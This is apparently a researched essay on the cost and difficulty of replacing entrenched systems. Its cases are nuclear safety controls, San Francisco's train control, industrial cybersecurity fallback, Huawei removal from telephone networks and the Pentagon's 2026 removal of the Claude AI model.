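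International standards sort safety functions into four levels by this probability, and the switch would fall in the second, which covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The figure depends on the sensor, the controller and its software, the valve, and the test schedule. If the owner postpones a shutdown so that staff test the switch only every four years, the risk doubles. If the owner changes the controller, engineers have to redo the analysis for one with no service record in that plant, while the old controller may have 30 years of recorded tests. Certification therefore raises exit cost regardless of whether the new equipment is better.

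The Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how long approval can take. Its two reactors started up in 1986 and 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and they still have analog safety controls, which use electrical signals and have no software. The plant's owner could not replace these until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended the operating licenses, which it did in January 2026 (NRC, 2026). Limerick is the first operating plant that the commission has allowed to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Approval is difficult partly because one software fault could disable functions that fail separately in the analog systems.

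World Nuclear News' *Limerick to digitalise safety system in US 'first'* reported a $50 million cost-shared government award when the plant still belonged to Exelon. Exelon spun off its power stations as Constellation in February 2022, so approval to install anything came about four years or more after the award. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and plans to do the work in phases during refueling stops, but gave no end date when it announced the approval.

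The licenses run until 2044 and 2049. In the formula for leaving by plan, each year of delay reduces the years of savings from the new controls while their cost stays the same. An owner whose plant has ten years left may reasonably decide never to replace its controls. But Constellation has paid the cost of going first, and the commission expects its review to make later approvals at other plants easier.

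### Floppy disks in the San Francisco subway

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) runs the Muni Metro light rail network. A computer system directs the trains in the tunnels, while drivers control them by sight on the streets. According to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project*, the agency installed the tunnel system in 1998 using 1980s technology, and it was meant to last 20 to 25 years. The system communicates with trains through cables along the track, more slowly than a dial-up modem. Staff load its software from floppy disks every morning, according to Industry Insider's *S.F. Muni OKs $212M Technology to Replace Floppy Disks*.

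Spare parts are a bigger problem for the system than the floppy disks that made it famous. The supplier can no longer provide some parts, and the agency has looked for replacements at other transit agencies and on eBay, according to Mass Transit. New York's subway has signals almost a century old, which the city is replacing on parts of the A and C lines in a $1.9 billion project described in Metro Magazine's *New York MTA Launches Historic $1.9B Signal, Track Modernization Project* (2026). Equipment that old can be easier to maintain than equipment from the 1990s, because a workshop can make a new mechanical part but not a discontinued chip.

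San Francisco's agency approved a $212 million contract with Hitachi Rail for a new system in 2024. The contract also provides for support after the work is done, for another $114 million, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The whole project will cost much more than the equipment. SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project Progress Update* (2025) divides the budget as follows, with a slightly lower figure for Hitachi:

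| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Train control supplier (Hitachi) | 207 |
| Management, engineering and consultants | 150 |
| Testing, training and operation support | 108 |
| Installation | 99 |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | 79 |
| Network and systems integration | 57 |
| Total | 700 |

Less than a third of the exit cost goes to the firm that supplies the new system, so a competitor offering the same equipment at half the price would have reduced the total by only about 15 percent.

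SFMTA plans to start on the streets, where there is no automatic system to disrupt. *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025), a funding application from Caltrans, the state transport department, describes this as a lower-risk way to learn before starting on the subway. The subway replacement should run from September 2027 to February 2030, and the last street section should finish in July 2034. SFMTA says the old system will stay in place for a time as a backup, so the agency will have the rollback option that TSB gave up. The agency once expected to finish by 2032, and the street demonstration has already slipped from late 2026 to 2027.

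In November 2025 the agency's staff told its board that if the old system failed completely, which they thought unlikely, they could rush the new one into service as early as 2029. An emergency replacement would therefore take more than three years. The agency has bought enough spare parts to cut the repair time for the central computer under Market Street from months to days, and Hitachi is moving its leading expert on the old system to San Francisco. Hitachi can do this because it took over the business of Thales, which had extended the old system to the city's newer Central Subway, as a resolution of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors shows. The agency is about to depend on Hitachi for another 20 years.

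Trains could probably still run in the tunnels without the computer, because drivers already drive by sight on the streets. But fewer trains would fit, and a subway that carries 30 trains an hour would soon be crowded.

### Why a known flaw often stays

Researchers regularly publish security flaws in control equipment, and the manufacturer often releases a patch, but a plant may take years to install it or never do so. Installing a patch usually means restarting the controller, which has to wait for a shutdown. The manufacturer of the whole machine may also need to confirm that the patched software still works with the other parts, and if the patch changes a safety system, the certified safety analysis has to be reviewed again. Manufacturers may no longer issue patches for old equipment.

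Fixing a flaw in a controller, or even replacing the controller, can also bring little benefit. Many controllers obey any command that reaches them, because the designers of older industrial networks assumed that only the plant's own staff would have access. An attacker on such a network does not need a flaw, and fixing or replacing one controller would leave the others just as exposed. Operators therefore put most of their effort into keeping attackers off the network.

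Current official advice accepts isolating unsupported devices for a limited time. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* with agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise operators to treat unsupported products as untrusted and never to rely on them for security. An operator should put such a device on its own section of the network, place modern equipment between it and the outside, and perhaps allow changes to its settings only in person. The agencies call these measures temporary and tell operators to set a timeline for replacement, but let them choose its length.

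American officials were much stricter about office networks. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to replace unsupported firewalls, routers and similar devices within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The deadline is realistic because an agency can buy an equivalent router and install it overnight, though telephone companies have found orders to remove Huawei equipment much harder to carry out. If San Francisco had been given 18 months to replace its train controls, it would probably have had to run fewer subway trains and drive them by sight.

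Nobody seems to know exactly how much unsupported control equipment is in use. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2023 found that a quarter of the industrial devices on its customers' networks ran unsupported operating systems. That figure covers only firms that paid Microsoft to monitor them, and they may be more careful than most. A newer survey of more than 330 industrial security specialists, SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), found that firms detected nearly half of security incidents within 24 hours but often took weeks to recover.

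### What isolation costs

Governments now want operators to be able to cut their control systems off from every other network in a crisis. The Australian Signals Directorate set a target of keeping essential services running through three months of isolation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends preparing for up to three months, and CISA asked American operators in May 2026 to plan for "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

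An Australian guide of July 2026, written with international partners, describes how an electricity company might isolate its control network in stages (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). The company first blocks access for employees working from home, then for those using office computers on site. Next it cuts all links between the office and control networks, then the less important links to other utilities, and finally all remaining links. The guide recommends testing all the vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal what it needs from another.

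When a control system is isolated from other networks, any automated task that crosses the boundary, such as sending meter readings to the billing department, becomes manual work. The isolated computers miss their updates, and staff have to bring files in on memory sticks, which can also carry malware. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is widely thought to have reached them that way. Companies with sites spread over a large area may not be able to isolate their systems fully, because the sites communicate over telephone companies' lines.

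A plant that relies on its office computers may have to stop if they are attacked, even if nobody has tampered with its controllers. In 2021 attackers broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast. The company shut down 8,850 kilometers of pipeline as a precaution, and the coast had fuel shortages for a week. Colonial could stop its control system at once but had not arranged to do without it.

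### Ukraine in 2015

The best-known case of successful manual fallback is from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operator stations at three regional electricity distributors. They had stolen passwords months earlier, after employees opened infected email attachments. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect a substation to the lines. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a North American industry body, reports that about 225,000 customers lost power.

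The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, flooded a call center so that customers could not report outages, and destroyed the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations. The operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, so the companies sent crews to close them by hand. Power came back within about six hours.

This worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies still employed enough people who knew the substations and could drive to them. The task was also short, since a closed breaker stays closed and the crew can go on to the next substation. The distributors had connected their substations to remote control but had kept the equipment and staff they relied on before.

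In Wired's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016), Kim Zetter reported that the control centers were not fully working more than two months after the attack, and that staff had to operate the breakers at 16 substations by hand. Zetter also noted that many American grid control systems have no manual backup, so a similar attack there could take longer to repair. Ukraine's less automated network was easier to restore, an advantage its owners probably had not planned.

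### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with 35,000 employees, lost its office systems on 19 March 2019 to ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay and disconnected its plants from the network. Its smelters continued to make metal almost normally, with more manual work, but the division that presses aluminum into shapes for customers, such as window frames and car parts, was producing at only about half its capacity two days later. After a week, the division was at 70 to 80 percent, but its building products unit had almost stopped.

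Most of the presses were undamaged, but the plants had lost the information on which alloy, shape and length each customer had ordered, and the systems that recorded output and sent invoices. Employees worked from paper instead. In *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019), the BBC's Joe Tidy reported that retired workers returned to some plants to show their colleagues the old way of running the lines, and that many other lines had to stop.

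Norsk Hydro estimated that the first week cost it between 300 and 350 million kroner, mostly in lost sales and margins. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, later put the total at nearly $71 million, so roughly half the loss came in the first week. The company also delayed its quarterly results by more than a month.

The Ukrainian crews had to restore a single known state, with every breaker closed. Norsk Hydro's workers had to make thousands of different products, so knowing how to run the presses was of little use without the orders. Manual fallback therefore requires a current copy of the information as well as people and equipment, and a company can keep that copy cheaply by printing it or storing it on a computer outside the main network. Some functions cannot be done manually, such as disconnecting a faulty power line, which protective devices do in a fraction of a second, before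 anyone could reach a switch.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Norsk Hydro still had people who had worked before the computers arrived. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a company cannot count on this for long. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation also removes the daily practice that would have prepared people to take over.

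Bainbridge described several things operators lose when they stop controlling a process themselves. Operators who control a process every day make a few well-timed adjustments, but after a year without doing so they tend to overcorrect, and the process swings back and forth. Their knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often, and they only learn whether an idea about the process is right by acting on it and seeing the result. They also lose track of the state of the process. An operator who has been controlling it all morning knows which temperatures are drifting, while one who takes over after an alarm has to work that out as the fault develops. Watching more carefully does not solve this, because people cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

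The operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, and this requires more skill than routine control. Bainbridge wrote of former manual operators that the automated systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The argument does not depend on the kind of machine, and researchers now ask whether people who hand work to AI models also lose the skills they need to take over.

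A later experiment with airline pilots supports part of this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots were rusty but could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing a failed instrument. The sample is small, and airline pilots have regular simulator training that most factory workers never get. Still, the result suggests that people lose the thinking skills before the manual ones. In a substation, closing a breaker is easier than knowing, without the control room's screens, which breakers are safe to close and in what order.

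Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and a plant that needs manual control once in 20 years may be much safer than one that people run by hand every day. Bainbridge suggested that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time each shift, or by training on a simulator where that would be too dangerous, although nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults. San Francisco's train drivers get this practice in their normal work because the agency never automated the street lines. The new system will cover those lines too, and if it takes over more of the driving, the agency will have to provide the practice some other way.

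Official advice has moved in the same direction. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends that operators routinely test their backups and standby systems to make sure they can operate safely by hand. The British-led guidance of January 2026 advises operators to consider whether they have a tested procedure for manual work before they add any new connection. Neither sets a minimum amount of practice. A factory that runs its lines by hand for one day a year at half its usual output loses half a day's production, or about 0.14 percent of its annual output. Preparing for three months of isolation would cost far more, because the factory would also need extra staff to relieve those doing the manual work.

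## Ordered removal of Huawei equipment from telephone networks

San Francisco's transit agency could decide when to replace its train controls, but governments set deadlines for telephone companies to remove equipment they had bought from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The United States government also promised to pay for the work. The removals therefore test whether state authority and public money can overcome entrenchment.

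The maker of a network's equipment usually also writes its software updates, which gives it continuing access to the equipment. American officials argued that China could force Huawei to use that access to spy on calls or shut networks down, since a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei denies that its equipment is a threat. There is little public evidence of actual spying, and the American case rested mainly on what Huawei could be forced to do.

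Britain decided to remove Huawei for a different reason. Its engineers had inspected Huawei's software for years and found it badly written, but did not blame the Chinese state for the flaws. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and let it supply up to 35 percent of the rest. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with other chips, and in July the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely.

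### Why the parts have to change together

A mobile network has radio equipment on masts, a *core* that identifies customers and routes their calls and data, and management software that lets engineers adjust the equipment remotely. Phones work with any maker's radio equipment because they follow common standards, but the parts inside the network are less interchangeable. A radio and the computer that processes its signals often communicate using the manufacturer's own protocol, and each maker's management software is designed mainly for its own equipment. Early 5G networks also used 4G equipment to set up each connection, which worked best when one company had made both. An operator that had to remove Huawei's 5G radios therefore often had to replace the 4G radios beside them.

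American operators described similar problems when they asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, for more time. In the FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), Point Broadband explains that it cannot remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it has replaced the equipment in 1,500 customers' homes, which requires each customer to let somebody in. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that the model its supplier had chosen did not work with its network. The right model was due at the end of May, followed by ten weeks of tuning.

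Coverage can fail during the replacement because crews may have to switch off the old equipment before the new equipment works. A mast often has no room for two sets of antennas, and two networks on the same frequencies interfere with each other. In a city, phones can usually connect to another mast nearby, but in the countryside there may not be one. After installation, engineers drive around measuring the signal, adjust the antennas, and check that emergency calls get through.

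Gogo, which provides internet connections to business aircraft, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country at once, as TSB did with most of its bank. First it must test the software in flight, obtain certification from the aviation regulator and update its customers' aircraft. In April 2026 it was still waiting for the final software, which was many months late.

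### The American program

In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, Congress told the FCC to reimburse smaller operators for removing, replacing and destroying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker. The program is widely known as "rip and replace".

Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but operators' approved cost estimates totaled $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). When the FCC approved the applications in July 2022, it could promise each operator only 39.5 percent of its costs. Viaero Wireless, a rural operator, said it lacked the money to finish with that share, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. In April 2025, the FCC raised the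 allocation to 100 percent for operators with up to two million customers. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies (FCC, 2026).

| Deadline for the smaller operators | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 at the latest, under the original rules | Most had not finished, and the FCC granted extensions |
| 8 May 2026, a year after full funding began | Operators had completed 53 of 126 applications by mid-June |
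| 8 November 2026 for most that received extensions in May | Two operators now have until February and March 2027 |

The 53 completed applications are 42 percent of the total, but the share of operators that have finished may differ, because some filed several applications and Viaero alone filed 22. In May 2026 the FCC extended the deadlines of 27 recipients with 65 applications between them, and said it expected no further extensions to be needed. It gave four more operators extra time in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September it gave second extensions to four of the original 27, as the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) shows.

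The removal of Chinese equipment is further along than these figures suggest, because an operator counts as finished only when it has also installed the replacement and disposed of the old equipment. By May, at least five of the 27 had removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. One of them, Advantage Cellular, was waiting for three pieces of new equipment, and another, Southern Ohio Communication Services, was waiting for a contractor to destroy its old equipment. A Utah provider paid $11,000 because it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

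Lack of money explains only part of the delay. By late May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, less than Congress had originally provided. Operators had good reason to hold back before 2025, since a company that expects to recover 39.5 percent of its costs cannot safely order a whole network. But a year after full funding arrived, more than half of the applications were unfinished.

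### Why small rural operators found it hardest

The largest American carriers had little Huawei equipment to remove. Small rural companies had bought it because it was cheap, and they had few engineers and little money to spare for rebuilding a network while keeping it in service.

The locations of the sites slowed the work. Union Telephone has 115 sites on federal, tribal or other public land, where it needs permission to build. Operators had a year to finish after full funding, but Union told the FCC that a typical federal or tribal permit takes 15 months and that some had taken 30 or even 51. Some federal permits then allow work for only three months a year or less. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska ships equipment by barge and takes it to some masts by helicopter when the weather allows. Pine Belt Cellular had to wait until autumn to work on one mast because of a migratory bird's nest.

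Small operators also had to compete for crews and parts. Country Wireless needed crews certified by the owner of its last five sites, and few such crews work in northern Wisconsin. The crew it had booked withdrew, and the replacement was not available until September. The FCC reports that about 35 percent of recipients had trouble getting equipment in spring 2026, up from 17 percent in its previous report. One reason is that building data centers for AI has increased demand for power equipment.

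Public money cannot shorten a permit review or train a tower crew within a few months. It may have worsened the shortages, because the operators were all ordering similar parts and hiring similar crews to meet the same deadline.

### Britain's deadlines

Britain ordered its large operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It did not compensate them. BT and Vodafone had told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that they needed at least five years and preferably seven. They said that removing the equipment within three years would cause blackouts, with some customers losing their signal for a couple of days. The government in effect gave them seven years.

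The British government set an earlier target, 28 January 2023, for removing Huawei from the core of the networks, which holds the most sensitive information. In October 2022 it sent legally binding directions to 35 operators and moved the core deadline to 31 December 2023, citing the pandemic, supply problems and the risk of disruption to customers. BT missed the new date as well, though it said it had moved nearly all its core traffic. In December 2018 BT had voluntarily promised to take Huawei out of the core of its mobile network within two years. Even with a large engineering staff, it took more than twice that long.

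Most of the cost figures are forecasts from 2020. BT expected to spend £500 million over five years. Vodafone told the committee that rapid removal would cost it a sum in the low billions. The government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. Operators had an incentive to give high estimates while they were lobbying for more time, so a published total of their actual spending would be a better guide.

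As of late 2026, the deadline for removing 5G equipment is a year away. The missed core deadlines are a bad sign, but radio equipment is easier to replace in stages. An operator can replace it in one area and fix any mistakes before moving to the next, whereas every customer depends on the core.

### Germany's slower removal

Germany let its operators keep more of the equipment. Under an agreement of July 2024, they were to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In the rest of the network, they had until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese makers' critical management software, but they could keep the antennas and radios.

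Replacing only Huawei's management software is much cheaper than replacing the radios too, since an operator does not have to send a crew to every mast. It also makes sense if the main fear is that somebody in China could use that software to switch off thousands of masts at once. It does less about flaws in the radios, and operators will still need Huawei's software updates for as long as they keep the radios. Separating the radios from Huawei's management software may also be difficult, for the reasons that made other operators replace the two together.

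In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a stricter law across the EU that would require mobile operators to remove key components from suppliers the Commission considers high-risk within three years of the suppliers being listed. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, reports that GSMA Intelligence put the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. GSMA Intelligence belongs to the mobile operators' trade association, which wants a milder law. But the approved cost estimates in the United States were 2.6 times what Congress first set aside, so the Commission's figure could easily be too low.

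### What orders and subsidies can do

A small operator would probably never have removed Huawei's equipment for commercial reasons. At Huawei's prices, the yearly saving from leaving was close to zero or negative, so no exit cost was low enough to justify leaving. If the security claim is right, the benefit of removal goes to the country as a whole. An order takes away the option of keeping the equipment, and a subsidy covers the spending that removal is certain to require. Together they led operators that would have kept the equipment for years to remove it.

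Neither removes the risk of a failed change, which still falls on the operator and its customers. Regulators have dealt with that risk mainly by extending deadlines. The British government postponed the core deadline partly to avoid disruption, and the FCC gave more time to operators that showed the delay was not their fault. A state can accept larger losses than a company can, but both governments let operators keep equipment they had called a threat to national security for another six or eleven months rather than risk a failure of telephone service.

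The US government could also have sped up the removal by paying the full cost at the start. The FCC gave most operators a new one-year deadline only in May 2025, almost three years after approving their applications, and many could not commit to a full replacement in the meantime. If the whole $4.98 billion had been available in 2022, more of them would probably have finished by 2025, before the shortage of memory chips and power equipment, although the remote sites would still have needed permits and good weather.

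Operators could replace Huawei's equipment with equipment from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea, and common standards let customers keep their phones. Even so, four years after their applications were approved, smaller American operators had completed fewer than half of them. If a system had no substitute on sale, somebody would have to build one before an order to remove it could be carried out.

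The removals have also left operators with fewer suppliers. In Britain, Ericsson and Nokia were the main alternatives to Huawei, so in 2020 the government set aside £250 million to bring in others. Vodafone chose Samsung to replace Huawei at some of its rural sites. A network that relies on two makers could face the same problem if one of them failed or a government banned it.

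## Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The systems in the earlier cases had mostly been in place for years or decades before anyone tried to remove them. Claude had been available on the US military's classified networks for about 15 months when, in February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using it. Its removal is the most direct evidence so far of what happens when an organization tries to get rid of an AI model that its staff rely on daily.

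Claude is a large language model, a program that has been trained on vast amounts of text and can read documents, answer questions and write prose or code. A user or another program sends it a written request, called a *prompt*, and it returns text. It can also work as an *agent*, carrying out a task in several steps and using other software to do so.

### How Claude reached classified networks

In November 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. The partners offered Claude to intelligence and defense agencies in an environment certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026)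 reports that Claude was the first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, to run on classified networks.

Claude had no authorized rival at the Pentagon for more than a year. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and its models quickly became part of the military's daily work, according to Air Force Times. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said Claude was "deeply embedded". He explained that other AI companies had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work alongside customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

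Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI program. Maven combines data from many sources to find things of military interest, such as possible targets, and to speed up decisions about them. Users had built many of its prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* quotes a source saying that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its own software.

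Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. It sat on top of existing software, so the databases and programs underneath would still work if the Pentagon removed it.

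### The dispute over limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that the military be free to use AI models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack without human intervention. The Pentagon argued that a supplier that restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

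Pentagon officials had also begun to worry about relying on one supplier. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said he had wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next fight. He was in effect applying the outage test, and concluded that the Pentagon had no alternative ready.

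### From the order to the last day of use

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. The order came about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to back down, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label bars contractors from using a supplier's products in military work, and the government usually reserves it for firms from hostile countries.

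CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the formal designation to 5 March, but the Air Force Times gives 3 March. In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior military leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, estimated that work to move those operations to another model could not begin for over a month. The Pentagon had called Claude an unacceptable risk on all its systems, but it judged that doing without Claude in wartime was worse. The American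 and British governments made a similar choice when they gave telephone companies more time to remove Huawei's equipment.

By July, the department-wide deadline had slipped to the end of September. In a 9 July memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

By August, Michael had told the news site Breitbart that the Pentagon had removed more than 90 percent of Anthropic's software (Harici, *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*). On 10 September he told reporters that about 90 percent had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain whether he was counting systems, users, requests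 or something else. If both figures were accurate, almost nothing moved between the two interviews, perhaps because the last tenth was the hardest. The figures may also have been rough guesses.

On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Ferreira (2026), citing the BBC, describes the break as complete in *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*. The announcement came 220 days after Trump's order and 33 days after Davies's deadline. According to Genbeta, nobody has explained the extra month.

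### When Claude left Maven

Officials and outside sources disagree about whether Claude has been removed from Maven, the most important system. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, whose account Genbeta summarizes, said that Claude was still in Maven in late September and that people were using it to analyze intelligence and support operations against Iran. The sources were former defense officials and contractors who had worked on the Pentagon's AI projects, and most spoke anonymously.

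Both sides' accounts may be unreliable. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the removal as quick and easy. Former officials may have outdated information, and some contractors resented the order. The accounts may also be compatible. Palantir could have made another model the standard in Maven during the summer while some commands kept older workflows that relied on Claude, which would lead managers and analysts to describe the change differently.

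The hardest part, replacing the model in a major wartime system, took Palantir no more than a few months if Michael is right, or about seven months if the BBC's sources are. In the second case, Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, was mistaken about one of its most important systems. Either is possible, because an organization this large may not have a complete list of the programs that send requests to a given model.

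### Changing the model and rebuilding the work around it

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models and installing new ones was simple. A program sends a language model text and receives text back, and another company's model can accept the same request, so an engineer may need to change only an address, an access key and a few settings. That connection is much simpler than the hundreds of links around a bank's ledger or the tax agency's master file.

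Replacing a model is difficult because people have adjusted their prompts and software to it. Suppose an analyst wants a daily list, drawn from several hundred reports, of ships that have changed course. Over a few weeks, the analyst finds a wording that makes the model give the position first, leave out fishing boats and flag conflicting reports. Another program reads the list and puts the ships on a map. A new model given the same prompt may include the fishing boats or put the date first, and the map will then be wrong or empty. Somebody has to notice the error, rewrite the prompt and test it again for every such task.

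Users had also built agents to search large amounts of data, and developers told the Air Force Times that changing supplier would mean losing them. Each step an agent takes depends on the one before, so an engineer moving an agent to a new model has to check how the model chooses its next step and uses other programs, as well as how it words its answers.

People also had to adjust, especially those who had built the most elaborate workflows. Kahn studies *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which answers need a second look. Kahn warned that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The Pentagon has not published a count of errors after the switch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted more of them in return for speed.

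Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

### Staff who waited and staff who went back to Excel

Some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told the Air Force Times that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which added to the work of leaving. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and leaving in a way that would let them return.

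TSB gave up its right to a copy of its old platform too early and had nothing to return to when the new one failed. At the Pentagon, the hope of returning to Claude slowed its removal. If an agency thinks a ban has an even chance of ending within six months, it has a good reason to put off rebuilding its workflows, since the work may be wasted. Staff would probably have removed Claude faster if everyone had believed the order was permanent, although one official said they were complying anyway because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

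In some offices, staff went back to doing by hand what Claude had done for them. One official said that people were searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This seems to have worked, though it was slower. These employees had probably searched data this way only a year or two earlier, so they still had the files and the skills. By contrast, Norsk Hydro's plants had to bring back retired workers to show their colleagues the old methods. Working by hand suits a report due in a few days better than rapid target identification, where speed was the main reason to use AI.

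Accounts differed on whether the new models were as good as Claude. One contractor, who was complaining about the order, told the Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael, who was defending the order, said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. A published test on the military's own tasks would settle the matter, but there does not seem to be one.

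### The estimates and the outcome

| Estimate | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than a month to start moving the tools used in Iran | Stanley, March | Finished by summer, according to Michael, or still in use in late September, according to the BBC's sources |
| 180 days to remove everything | Davies, March | 213 days at most |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders | About 7 months for the whole removal |
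| Finished by the end of September | Michael, September | Department confirmed it on 5 October |

The official deadline was therefore too short by about a fifth, and the longest outside estimate was more than twice the actual time. TSB took over two years to leave Lloyds's platform. Saunders's figure may still be right for the case he described, an entirely new system. Palantir could keep Maven and change the model inside it, which left the security reviewers less to examine. The Pentagon also approves its own systems, so its leaders could give this work priority, whereas the owner of the Limerick nuclear plant had to wait for an outside regulator.

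The rival companies were eager to take over. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the military's unclassified AI portal, GenAI.mil, added an OpenAI product only on 31 August, after months of security testing.

Removing Claude may also have been quicker than replacing everything it did. The October statement covers only whether the department still used Anthropic's products, not how many of the old workflows and agents had been rebuilt, how many offices were still using Excel, or whether all the contractors had finished. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the change cost. Saunders expected it to be expensive and to reduce productivity.

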